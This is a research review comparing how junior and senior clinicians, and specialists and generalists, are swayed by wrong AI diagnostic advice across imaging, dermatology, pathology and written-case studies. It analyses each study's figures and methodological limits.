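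RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* reports that readers with the more accurate model increased the share of tumours they detected from 53% to 63% and raised fewer false alarms. Readers with the less accurate model did not improve, yet they changed their original reading to follow the AI in 59% of 386 cases, compared with 67% of 334 cases for the other group. The readers apparently noticed some difference in quality but still followed the weaker model most of the time.

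Seniority made no clear difference to accuracy with the AI. Morton reports in *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs* that Lee and colleagues tested reader characteristics including expertise, experience with AI and attitudes towards it, and that none had a significant effect. An accurate first reading, a correct suggestion, the better model and the difficulty of the case all predicted whether the second reading was accurate.

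Lee and colleagues measured accuracy over right and wrong suggestions together, so their result does not necessarily contradict the mammography experiment. If residents gained more from good suggestions and lost more from bad ones, the two effects could cancel out. The analysis also adjusted for whether each first reading was accurate. If senior radiologists do better with AI only because their first readings are more often right, the analysis would show no separate effect of seniority.

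The readers also differed in experience. Lee's residents had at least two years, while Dratsch's least experienced group had only a few months of mammography. There could be a large gap between complete beginners and experts but only a small one between residents and specialists. One of Lee's co-authors worked for Lunit, which sells AI for chest X-rays, but this has no obvious bearing on the result about seniority.

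Senior readers can also benefit from changing their minds when the software disagrees with them. RSNA describes a thoracic radiologist with 16 years of experience who first read a patient's X-ray as normal, then changed the reading after the more accurate model marked a possible cancer. A scan showed a 6.8 cm mass, which proved to be cancer.

### Other tests of the mammography result

A brain imaging study most closely matches the pattern in Dratsch's experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with AI and once without. The important cases were those where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there.

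Inexperienced readers rated these cases as unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI and 23.3% with the false marks. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

The three groups were almost equally accurate on these cases without AI, so differences in starting accuracy cannot easily explain why the false marks affected them so differently. This makes the study stronger evidence for an effect of seniority than the mammography experiment, which had no such baseline. But each percentage rests on only 30 readings, and a few unusual readers could have produced the pattern. The false marks also had no effect on the very experienced group, whereas in the mammography experiment even the most senior readers were much less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

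In the mammography pilot study *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), the average error did not differ significantly with radiologists' experience of mammography or of AI, although their decisions were strongly associated with the AI suggestions. The researchers varied the explanations that came with the suggestions and the attitudes towards AI that they encouraged in readers beforehand.

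The average may not have been able to detect a difference between groups. For readers with little experience of AI, it was close to zero (0.05), but individual values varied widely (standard deviation 0.83), which suggests that over-diagnoses and under-diagnoses cancelled each other out. Two groups could then have the same average even if one made many more mistakes.

In the most recent mammography study, readers resisted one type of wrong advice but not another. Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published the eye-tracking study in July 2026, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes it. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas and scored each from 0 to 100. The researchers chose a set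 of cases with an unusually large number of AI errors, including 14 cancers that the tool had missed and 14 cases where it had raised a false alarm.

On the cancers the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Their eyes also settled on these images slightly less often and for slightly shorter periods. This fits the attention account, in which people search less carefully when they already have a machine's result. However, the changes in gaze were very small compared with the fall in detection.

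False alarms had the opposite effect from the one in Dratsch's experiment. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases with false alarms when they used AI, compared with 21% without it. This may be partly because a low score next to a mark reassured readers who were already worried, whereas a BI-RADS category alone does not indicate doubt. On one normal mammogram, for example, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when reading alone. The AI marked three areas but gave them scores of only 35%, 35% and 10%, and only two readers marked anything after seeing them.

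The study reports combined figures for all ten readers, so it is unclear whether juniors or seniors missed more of the unmarked cancers. In an editorial published with the study, the radiologist Paola Clauser called for particular care in preparing residents and young radiologists. The clearest evidence that they are more easily swayed comes from categories that were too high and marks where nothing was wrong, and it may not apply to cancers the software leaves unmarked.

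## Junior and senior clinicians in dermatology, pathology and ear examination

Researchers have also given wrong advice to dermatologists, pathologists and general practitioners diagnosing from images. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) used images of skin lesions in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, as did Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Rosbach and colleagues used images of tumour tissue, and a Swedish team used images of eardrums in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. Unlike Dratsch and colleagues in their mammography experiment, all four teams recorded what participants decided without advice.

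| Study | Participants given wrong advice | Measure of experience | Share of wrong advice | When they made the first decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and colleagues | 155 online participants | Years of using a dermatoscope | 2 planted errors in a set of 17 images, plus the software's own mistakes | Just before the advice |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | Years in dermatology | 5 of 24 (21%), planted | Just before the advice |
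| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Years in the field, in four bands | Real errors, substantial on about half of 20 images | Two weeks earlier |
| *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* | 259 general practitioners, trainees and students | Years of clinical work, in four bands | 3 of 21 (14%), planted | Earlier in the same session |

### Skin lesions

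Tschandl's participants looked at images from a dermatoscope, a handheld magnifier for examining skin, and chose one of seven diagnoses, such as melanoma or a harmless mole. They then saw an image classifier's probability for each diagnosis and could change their answer. The classifier was right on about 80% of a standard set of test images.

The main experiment had 302 participants, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. The probabilities raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. The least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, and the experts changed 14.7%. Beginners usually have more wrong answers to correct, so the gap does not show that they were more gullible.

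In a second experiment in early 2020, Tschandl and colleagues took cases where the classifier had favoured the correct diagnosis and rearranged its probabilities to favour a random wrong one. Participants' accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 percentage points with the genuine probabilities and fell by a median of 6.3 points with the altered ones. They report that all experience groups were susceptible, including people who had used a dermatoscope for more than 10 years.

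This is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts, but it does not show whether experts are harder to mislead than beginners. Only 14 participants had more than 10 years of experience, and each set of images contained two planted errors. Those errors may also have been unusually persuasive. They were made by moving high probabilities from right diagnoses to wrong ones, and participants changed their minds more often when the classifier gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than it gave theirs. If a classifier usually gives its top diagnosis a lower probability when it makes a genuine mistake, doctors should find those mistakes easier to resist.

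In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), dermatologists judged from a single image whether a lesion needed a biopsy, then saw advice and could revise their answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a later analysis of data from this kind of experiment, reports 37 dermatologists and a classifier accuracy of 83%. The more experienced dermatologists were less likely to respond to advice at all. When they did respond, experience had no significant effect on how much they changed their answers. This result doesn't separate good advice from bad, so the more experienced dermatologists may have been ignoring both.

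Küper and colleagues could examine that possibility because they knew which advice was wrong. Between June and September 2023, their participants rated 24 lesions on a sliding scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". They then saw a simulated AI system's rating and could change their own. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was about 80% accurate. Participants had worked in dermatology for an average of 15.5 years, with a range of 0 to 50.

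The team registered its hypotheses before collecting data, and four of the eight held:

- Dermatologists relied less on wrong advice than on correct advice, although the difference was small.
- Those who trusted the system more also relied on it more.
- People with a general tendency to trust technology relied on the system more, because they trusted it more.
- More experienced dermatologists trusted the system less and relied on it less.

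A dermatologist's confidence in the first decision did not change the link between trust and reliance. Enthusiasm for technology, feeling in control of it and enjoying hard thinking had no significant effect on trust or reliance.

As hypothesized, more experienced dermatologists relied less on advice because of lower trust, but the effect was tiny. Each additional year in dermatology reduced the weight of advice by about 0.001 through lower trust, so 20 years would reduce it by 0.02 on a scale where 1 means full adoption. The same 20 years would raise the share of correct decisions that dermatologists kept despite wrong advice by about two percentage points. These figures include only the effect of experience through trust. Küper and colleagues also found effects that did not involve trust, so the full effect on reliance is probably larger.

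Experienced dermatologists also accepted less of the correct advice, so their caution brought no clear benefit overall. Accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.3% among dermatologists with up to five years of experience and from 64.1% to 65.2% among those with more, and the gains did not differ significantly. Both groups would have reached 79% by accepting every suggestion.

Those starting figures are almost identical, and years of experience did not correlate with accuracy, so the more experienced dermatologists had no better reason than their juniors to reject a system with 80% accuracy. Research on advice-taking finds that people who feel knowledgeable discount all advice, and this fits the experienced dermatologists' behaviour better than rational weighting does.

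Two features of the study weaken the finding. The researchers had planned to test all the personal characteristics in a single statistical model, but that model fitted the data poorly, so they tested each characteristic separately. They also asked about trust after the task. A dermatologist might have reported low trust because they had disagreed with the system throughout, so the answers cannot show that low trust caused the low reliance.

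Dermatologists rarely changed their decisions in either direction. They abandoned a correct first decision in 82 of the 569 cases where the advice was wrong (14%), and accepted correct advice in only 10% of the cases where they had been wrong. Experience can make little difference when people hardly use the advice. The number of harmful switches also depends on the scoring. Küper and colleagues treated any rating from 41 to 60 as incorrect, so a dermatologist who moved from 65 to 58 on a melanoma was counted as making a harmful switch despite becoming only slightly less sure.

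The researchers' finding that more experienced participants were harder to mislead is compatible with Tschandl's result, although they write that the two contradict each other. Wrong advice can lower accuracy at every level of experience and still lower it less among the most experienced.

Küper and colleagues suggest that explanations could help experienced doctors engage with advice they would otherwise dismiss, but there is little evidence of this so far. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), explanations improved accuracy compared with AI advice alone, but the improvement did not correlate with experience across 61 dermatologists.

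Most of these tools classified images, and the experiments are now several years old. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer written dermatology questions with help from a language model that cited its sources. At least 33 of the 46 had four or more years of experience after residency. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the model was wrong, and the physician switched to a wrong answer in 17 of them (35%). The number of cases is small, but it suggests that a newer kind of tool can still mislead a fairly senior group.

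### Tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues distinguish automation bias from anchoring. They count only harmful changes of decision as automation bias, but count any shift towards the software's figure as anchoring, even if the decision stays the same.

The study classed estimates as correct or incorrect using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the share a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. Suppose a sample contains 20%, and a pathologist first estimates 22%, sees a prediction of 35% and settles on 28%. That is a harmful switch, because the laboratory would now sequence a sample with too few tumour cells. If the sample contained 60% and the same pathologist moved from 65% to 75%, the software would have made the estimate worse without changing the decision, and the change would count only as anchoring.

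The experts switched from a correct decision to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assisted estimates (7%) and from a wrong decision to a correct one in only 29, so the advice did slightly more harm than good near the threshold. But their average error fell when they used the software, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

To test for anchoring, the researchers modelled each final estimate as a mixture of the pathologist's own earlier estimate (weight 0.55) and the software's prediction (weight 0.44). Weights this close to the 0.5 benchmark are not evidence of bias in themselves. Stronger evidence is that pathologists still moved towards the software's prediction, though by less, when it was further from the truth than their own earlier estimate.

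Using separate sessions probably exaggerates this pull. Someone who never looked at the prediction would still tend to give high estimates where the prediction was high, because both rise with the true share of tumour cells.

More experienced pathologists relied less on predictions in a study by Rosbach and colleagues, which scored reliance from 0 (ignoring the prediction) to 1 (adopting it). The score fell by 0.06 with each step up the four experience bands. By that estimate, a pathologist with more than 15 years in the field would score 0.18 lower than one with less than five. But only two of the 28 participants had less than five years' experience, and 15 had more than 15 years, so the study mostly compares established pathologists with one another.

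The score also measures how far an estimate moves but not in which direction. An expert who first estimates 40%, sees a prediction of 60% and then says 30% has moved away from the advice but still receives a reliance score of 0.25. Senior pathologists may therefore score lower simply because their estimates are steadier from one session to the next. The researchers also did not analyse harmful switches by experience, so their result cannot show that senior pathologists were better at resisting wrong predictions.

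Time pressure had a clearer effect on the size of the mistakes than on their number. Participants made 19 harmful switches in 280 estimates with a 10-second countdown and 19 in 280 without it. The final estimates in those switches were an average of 27.8 percentage points from the truth under time pressure, compared with 19.4 points without it. Reliance across all estimates also rose under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. There were too few harmful switches to rule out a moderate effect on their frequency. A countdown on each image also poorly reproduces the pressure of a working day, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

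### Eardrums

The ear experiment included people at an earlier stage of training. Between September 2023 and June 2024, medical students, trainees in general practice and qualified general practitioners in Sweden classified 21 photographs of children's eardrums as normal, acute otitis media (an infection that may call for antibiotics) or otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum). They saw each image for 30 seconds, then saw all 21 again in a new order with probability scores from a supposed AI. One of the researchers had invented the scores, and nobody told the participants that the AI was fictitious.

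The table gives the results by clinical experience. The last column comes from the paper's ratios, which compare how many correct first answers participants abandoned after wrong advice with how many they kept.

| Clinical experience | Participants | Accuracy on all 21 images, alone and with advice | Accuracy on the 3 images with wrong advice, alone and with advice | Correct first answers abandoned after wrong advice |
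|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 64%, then 74% | 35%, then 17% | About 58% |
| Up to 5 years | 78 | 61%, then 73% | 40%, then 24% | About 55% |
| 6 to 10 years | 74 | 64%, then 75% | 42%, then 27% | About 52% |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 69%, then 80% | 56%, then 36% | About 47% |

The most experienced doctors gained 11 points overall, and doctors with up to five years of experience gained 12. Students and the least experienced doctors followed wrong advice most often, and the rate fell steadily with experience.

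On the three images with wrong advice, the accuracy of the most experienced doctors fell by 20 points, the largest fall of the four groups. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that these doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". Their accuracy fell so far because they started with more correct answers and abandoned nearly half of them. Their ratio of 0.9 means only that they kept slightly more correct answers than they abandoned.

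The steady fall in the last column could also easily be due to chance. The 11-point gap between students and the most experienced doctors is based on about 77 correct first answers from the students and about 57 from the doctors, and all the answers concern the same three images.

Part of the 54% rate of harmful switches in the whole sample probably reflects unsteady answers rather than the influence of the advice. When the Swedish participants had given a correct answer and the AI agreed with it, they still changed to a wrong answer in 284 of 3,132 cases (9%). This happened in only 6 of 2,853 cases in Küper's experiment, where dermatologists revised a rating they had just made. The Swedish participants answered afresh some minutes later, with the images in a different order, and many must have been guessing. Guessing would also have been more common on the three images with wrong advice,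 which participants found harder from the start.

One result suggests that the experienced doctors used the advice with more judgment. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they corrected it about 60% of the time, compared with about 48% for students. In Küper's study, experience made dermatologists less receptive to both correct and incorrect advice. Here the most experienced group accepted more of the correct advice and, if the gap is real, slightly less of the incorrect advice, which general distrust of software would not explain.

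### Sorting the results

Of the four studies, only Küper's gives reasonably direct evidence that experience protected clinicians from wrong advice. The protection was slight, and the experienced dermatologists also rejected more of the correct advice.

The ear experiment is one of the studies in which experience did not protect clinicians from wrong advice. The most experienced doctors lost at least as much accuracy as the students. They made harmful switches less often, but that difference could be due to chance. Tschandl's experiment supports the narrower point that long experience does not make clinicians immune to wrong advice.

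Two studies were too small to settle how much experience helps. Tschandl's most experienced group had 14 participants, and Rosbach's least experienced group had two.

None of the four studies found as wide a gap between junior and senior readers as the mammography experiment did. A lack of beginners could explain this in the pathology study, but the ear experiment included 73 students. The explanation there may be how experience was measured. The Swedish researchers counted years of clinical work, which they acknowledge may not match experience of diagnosing ear disease, whereas Dratsch's most experienced mammography readers had years more practice at the task itself.

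## Specialists and generalists given the same advice

A doctor's specialty is often a better guide to how well they know a task than their years of clinical work. An internist with 20 years of experience may be close to a novice at reading X-rays, unlike a third-year radiology resident.

Accuracy in diagnosing skin disease can depend more on specialty than on seniority. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) asked doctors to name skin diseases from single photographs. Before they saw any advice, qualified dermatologists gave the right leading diagnosis for 27% of images and dermatology residents for 24%. Primary-care physicians, who are generalists, were right for 14%.

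### Wrong advice on chest X-rays

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, all practising in the United States or Canada. Both groups included residents. The internal and emergency physicians often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them, so they are the generalists for this task.

Each participant reviewed eight cases online. Each case had an X-ray, a short clinical history and written advice with findings and a primary diagnosis. The advice was right for six cases and wrong for two, chosen at random for each participant. Human experts wrote all the advice, so the results don't measure any AI model's performance. Some participants read that the advice came from "CHEST-AI", a model that performed on par with experts, and the others read that it came from an experienced radiologist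 with the same record.

The radiologists were 40.10 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the generalists were 37.53 points more accurate. By that measure, wrong advice affected both groups about equally. Yet the generalists were much more likely to get both of their wrongly advised cases wrong. The table shows both results. The rows marked "calculated" are derived from the published figures.

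| Result | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected both pieces of wrong advice | 28.26% | 17.32% |
| Rejected one of the two (calculated) | 44.20% | 40.95% |
| Followed both | 27.54% | 41.73% |
| Average accuracy with wrong advice (calculated) | about 50% | about 38% |
| Average accuracy with right advice (calculated) | about 90% | about 75% |
| Difference between right and wrong advice | 40.10 points | 37.53 points |

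Both results can be true because the last row measures a difference and the others measure levels. The radiologists did better than the generalists by about 15 points with right advice and about 13 points with wrong advice, so the gap between right and wrong advice was nearly the same for both groups.

Although accuracy fell by similar amounts in both groups, radiologists were much better than generalists at telling right advice from wrong. Participants could agree with the suggested diagnosis, agree with a slight modification, or disagree and give their own. Gaube and colleagues counted agreement as correct when the advice was right and disagreement as correct when it was wrong, so the accuracy figures can be converted into rates of agreement. Radiologists accepted about 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, a gap of 40 points. Generalists accepted about 75% of the right advice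 and 62% of the wrong advice, a gap of 13 points.

The generalists' accuracy fell no more than the radiologists' did, partly because the generalists rejected so much correct advice. If they had accepted correct advice as often as the radiologists did, their accuracy would have fallen by about 53 points. Like the junior readers in the mammography experiment, the generalists would have been more accurate if they had copied every suggestion (75%, against about 66%). The radiologists averaged about 80%, so their judgment improved on the advice.

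Participants' ratings of the advice fit this pattern. On a seven-point quality scale, radiologists rated wrong advice about a point lower than right advice, while generalists rated it only 0.4 points lower.

The scoring may overstate the generalists' accuracy. A doctor who rejected a wrong diagnosis but replaced it with another wrong one was still scored as correct, and generalists probably made this mistake more often. Also, no one read the X-rays without advice, so the experiment cannot show how many of the wrong answers the advice caused.

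### Susceptible doctors or bad luck?

Gaube and colleagues called participants "susceptible" if they gave the wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong. If each generalist had had a 62% chance of following any piece of wrong advice, about 39% would have followed both pieces and 14% would have rejected both. The actual figures were about 42% and 17%. The same calculation for radiologists gives about 25% for each outcome, and the actual figures were about 28%.

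Chance alone would therefore produce most of the apparent split between susceptible and critical doctors. Some doctors may be easier to sway than their colleagues, but two cases per doctor are too few to identify them. The evidence for a difference between the specialties is stronger. Gaube and colleagues analysed the groups separately and did not test the difference between them, but a 14-point gap in the share who followed both pieces of wrong advice would be unusual by chance in groups of this size.

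None of the personal characteristics measured predicted susceptibility in either group. These included years of practice, gender, knowledge of AI, attitude towards it, and beliefs about professional autonomy. We would expect this if the susceptibility label mostly reflected chance.

Years of practice predicted overall accuracy among the radiologists, but not among the generalists. This fits the idea that people get better with time at the tasks their job involves. The radiologists had also practised longer, averaging 7.2 years compared with 3.8 in internal medicine and 6.0 in emergency medicine, so seniority may account for a little of the gap between the groups.

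Radiologists rated the same advice about half a point lower when it carried the AI label, but the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Generalists did not clearly rate either source higher, and they also followed both about equally. A hospital whose radiologists say in a survey that they are sceptical of AI should therefore not assume that they will resist its mistakes.

Wrong advice lowered accuracy in all eight cases. Two cases with large falls in accuracy required the doctor to check behind the heart and at the tips of the lungs, where doctors often miss disease. A doctor who does not look there will see nothing to contradict the advice. Another case was hard whichever advice doctors received, possibly because overlapping ribs looked like a nodule.

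### Right advice with arrows

Two years later, the team used the same cases to study who benefits from an explanation. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave only correct advice to 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians and 106 radiologists. For half the cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on. The analysis covered six of the eight cases, because one X-ray was normal and a technical fault had removed the arrows from another.

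This sample separates specialty from seniority better than the first. The generalists had practised slightly longer than the radiologists (an average of 10.8 years versus 9.5), but the radiologists were still more accurate after adjustment for years of experience.

Adding arrows to the advice raised the generalists' accuracy by a statistically significant 5.66 percentage points. The radiologists' gain of 3.41 points was not significant. With arrows and an AI label, generalists reached 86.8% accuracy, close to the radiologists' 88.0% with no arrows and a human label.

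The title's claim that "non-task experts" benefit is fair, but the results do not establish that they benefit more than radiologists. The two gains differ by only about two points, and a significant gain in one group but not the other does not show that the gains differ significantly. The radiologists also had less room to improve, and on the hardest case the arrows seem to have helped them substantially too.

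Because all the advice was right, participants could score a point only by agreeing with it. The arrows might have helped generalists see the abnormality for themselves, or they might have just made the advice more persuasive. If they just made it more persuasive, arrows pointing to the wrong place would do harm. Gaube and colleagues expected that their participants would also have failed to reject wrong advice, and called for research on the explanations that accompany wrong advice.

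The radiologists' lower opinion of AI did not recur in this experiment. Participants in 2021 rated the AI's correct advice lower than participants in 2023 did, while both groups rated the supposed human almost the same. The researchers suggest that people forgive an AI less readily once they have seen it make a mistake.

### Dermatologists and primary-care physicians

Groh and colleagues recorded doctors' decisions before and after they saw the software's advice. Their main analysis of the advice covers 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians, who typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. If the software suggested a different diagnosis, they could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their leading diagnosis.

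Participants received suggestions from one of two versions of the software. The ordinary version was right 47% of the time. The researchers raised the other version's accuracy to 84% by correcting many of its errors, to imitate a future system. Nobody told the doctors how accurate their version was, but they saw the correct diagnosis after each image and could judge this for themselves.

On the eight main diseases in the study, the ordinary version raised the accuracy of the leading diagnosis from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary-care physicians. Both groups gained nine points, but the generalists' proportional gain was about twice as large because they started lower. The generalists also gained more points when the researchers counted a case as correct if the right disease appeared anywhere on the list, rising from 17% to 47%, compared with 37% to 60% for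 the dermatologists.

Wrong suggestions did little damage, lowering accuracy by 1.2 percentage points in each group on the images where they appeared. Doctors in both groups replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of observations. These figures appear to count all wrong suggestions, including those given to doctors who were already wrong. If unaided accuracy on these images was about average, the dermatologists abandoned roughly 4% of their correct leading diagnoses and the primary-care physicians roughly 9%. The primary-care physicians may therefore have been easier to sway, but the numbers are too small and the assumption about unaided accuracy too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

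When all of a doctor's own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists made the wrong suggestion their leading diagnosis in 10% of cases and primary-care physicians in 14%. These changes replaced one error with another, so they did not affect accuracy. In a clinic, however, the new error could lead to a different and possibly worse treatment.

Doctors made harmful switches far less often than in most of the experiments on wrong advice. This may be partly because they could add a suggestion to their list without giving up their own diagnosis. Screen layout also mattered, as participants used the button for replacing the leading diagnosis nine percentage points less often when the researchers moved it from the top to the bottom. Regular feedback probably helped too, since it showed users of the ordinary version that its suggestions were often wrong.

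Primary-care physicians responded to the quality of the software about as much as dermatologists did. On images where both versions of the software made the same suggestion, primary-care physicians changed their list in 54% of cases with the ordinary version and 61% with the improved one. For dermatologists, the figures were 40% and 47%. Both groups had apparently learned from other images how much to trust their version.

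But the generalists had more trouble judging which individual suggestions to accept. The ordinary version was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, yet it widened the gap between primary-care physicians' accuracy on light skin and on dark skin by five points. It had no clear effect on the gap among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Even unbiased software can therefore increase inequality between patients if its users can check its advice better for some patients than for others.

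### Training in wound care

Specialist knowledge does not always divide by profession. Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, tested 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany on photographs of chronic wounds. Participants judged whether the skin at the edge of each wound was macerated (softened and damaged by moisture). They judged six images alone and then six with AI recommendations, three of which were wrong. The researchers did not warn them that recommendations could be wrong.

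Participants with certified wound-care training agreed with 29.1% of the wrong recommendations, and those without it agreed with 45.8%. An "unsure" answer counted as half an agreement. The difference between nurses (39.4%) and physicians (37.5%) was much smaller. After adjustment for other factors, including unaided performance, wound-care training lowered agreement by 12.5 points and being a physician lowered it by 9.1. Age made no difference, which again suggests that knowledge of the task matters more than general seniority.

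Kücking and colleagues measured agreement with wrong advice, not harmful switches. They adjusted for unaided performance, but this only partly makes up for the difference because the adjustment is based on six images per person. People who choose to take a wound-care course may also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

The researchers conclude that non-specialists stand to gain most from such software and are most susceptible to its errors. Their analysis supports the second claim but provides no evidence for the first, because it covers only wrong recommendations.

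*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis, covers both kinds. It draws on 1,338 decisions by 223 physicians and nurses in a very similar experiment, and the two papers may share participants. Compared with a wrong recommendation, a right one multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 10. Someone with an even chance of being correct after a wrong recommendation would have about a 91% chance after a right one. Relevant qualifications multiplied the odds by only 1.40, longer work experience by 1.89 and high unaided performance by 2.44.

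The quality of the advice thus mattered more than any characteristic of the person who received it. The figures for qualifications and experience combine accuracy on right and wrong recommendations, so they do not show that qualified staff were better at resisting the wrong ones. Profession had no significant effect this time, which casts some doubt on the earlier difference between physicians and nurses.

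The definition of a specialist is itself debatable. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (2025) counted dermatology residents, dermatologists and nurses with wound-care training as formally qualified, but acknowledges that some surgeons it left out may also have had relevant qualifications.

### General and subspecialised radiologists

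Radiologists also specialise further, for instance in chest or brain imaging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, with or without advice from GPT-4, a language model first released in 2023. The advice came as a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses or a step-by-step explanation.

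Among both general and subspecialised radiologists, those who saw step-by-step explanations were more accurate than those who saw lists. Even subspecialists working on cases in their own field were 13 percentage points more accurate with step-by-step explanations than without advice.

Comparing the two groups is difficult because participants could name several fields, and at least 22 counted as both general and subspecialised. The researchers also assessed general radiologists on all 20 cases but subspecialists only on those that matched their field. Their figures for following wrong advice combine the two groups, so the study does not show which group GPT-4's errors swayed more.

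### Greater benefit and greater risk

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), a study of software that looks for collapsed lungs, says that "gain and risk concentrate in the same group", meaning junior doctors. This claim combines one study that found large gains with the mammography experiment that found large losses. In the paper's own results, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases, which shows that doctors who are senior in another specialty can also gain.

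The same dilemma applies to generalists, although the evidence that they accept more wrong advice is stronger than the evidence that they gain more from help. In Gaube's study, generalists accepted more wrong advice than radiologists did, and in Kücking's, untrained participants accepted more than trained ones. In Groh's study, primary-care physicians and dermatologists both improved by nine points on the leading diagnosis, which was a larger gain for the primary-care physicians relative to where they started. The primary-care physicians also improved more on their full lists of diagnoses.

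Generalists can still benefit from the tool even though they are easier to sway. Suppose, for illustration, that generalists working alone read 60% of X-rays correctly and radiologists 80%, and that both respond to advice as they did in Gaube's 2021 experiment. A tool that was right about 60% of the time would then leave generalists' accuracy unchanged, while radiologists would need one that was right about 75% of the time to do as well as they did alone. With a tool that was right 75% of the time, generalists' accuracy would rise by about six percentage points and radiologists' would not improve.

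The case for giving generalists decision support also depends on who would otherwise read the image. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians without radiology training often read X-rays themselves at night, at weekends and in rural areas. Those patients would have a generalist reading their X-rays with or without the software. The case is weaker where a specialist is available. In Groh's experiment, primary-care physicians using the ordinary version of the software were still five points less accurate than dermatologists working alone. They were more accurate than the dermatologists, by four points, only when they used the artificially improved version.

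A tool for generalists therefore needs stronger evidence of its accuracy than one for specialists, even if generalists can benefit from a less accurate tool. Radiologists in the 2021 experiment caught about half of the wrong advice, and generalists caught little more than a third. A hospital that gives software to its emergency department would need to test the software's accuracy on the hospital's own patients, because the doctors there will correct fewer of its mistakes than specialists would.

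## Experiments with written cases and language-model advice

Much of specialists' advantage on X-rays and skin photographs came from their skill in reading images. That skill matters much less in written cases, which already describe the symptoms, examination and test results. Everyone starts with the same findings, so experience can help only through knowledge of diseases and skill in reasoning. Researchers have tested advice on written cases since the 1990s, but few have compared how junior and senior clinicians respond when the advice is wrong.

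### Early diagnostic programs

In *Enhancement of Clinicians' Diagnostic Reasoning by Computer-Based Consultation* (1999), Friedman, Elstein and colleagues recruited 72 each of medical students, residents and faculty physicians (senior doctors who teach at university hospitals). For each of nine difficult cases based on real patients, participants listed possible diagnoses, consulted either ILIAD or Quick Medical Reference, and revised their list. Both programs were expert systems of the kind Arnold and Sutton had in mind. The user typed in the patient's findings, and the program returned a ranked list of diseases.

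Participants' lists included the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and 45.4% afterwards. Students improved more than residents and faculty, although the difference only just reached statistical significance.

In about 6% of cases, participants dropped a correct diagnosis after using the program. This is at the bottom of the 6% to 11% range for harmful switches in the early clinical studies, but it is a share of all cases. Participants dropped the correct diagnosis in about 15% of the cases where they started with it. The net gain was also about six points, so they must have added a correct diagnosis in roughly 12% of cases, or about two helpful switches for each harmful one.

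The 6% figure combines all three levels, so it does not show whether the students, who gained most, also lost most. Separate figures would also be hard to compare, because the program's suggestions depended on which findings the user entered. An experienced doctor who picks out the important findings may get a better list than a student with the same case. If faculty made fewer harmful switches, it might be because they received better advice, not because they resisted bad advice more often. Later experimenters avoided this problem by giving everyone the same suggestions.

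### Referring children for autism assessment

The most striking recent difference between trainees and trained clinicians comes from a very small experiment, reported in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-one clinicians and medical students each read the notes on four real children, two with help from software and two without, and said whether they would refer each child for an autism evaluation.

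The software uses BioBERT, a language model that classifies text but does not write it. It underlines sentences that describe behaviour relevant to autism, links each to a diagnostic criterion, and suggests a diagnosis by counting the criteria met. Leroy and colleagues chose eight cases, two of which had a wrong suggestion. Participants' decisions were correct 62.5% of the time when the suggestion was right and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong. The table shows the results by training.

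| Group | Correct without the software | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in training | 13 of 20 (65%) | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Training completed | 15 of 22 (68%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

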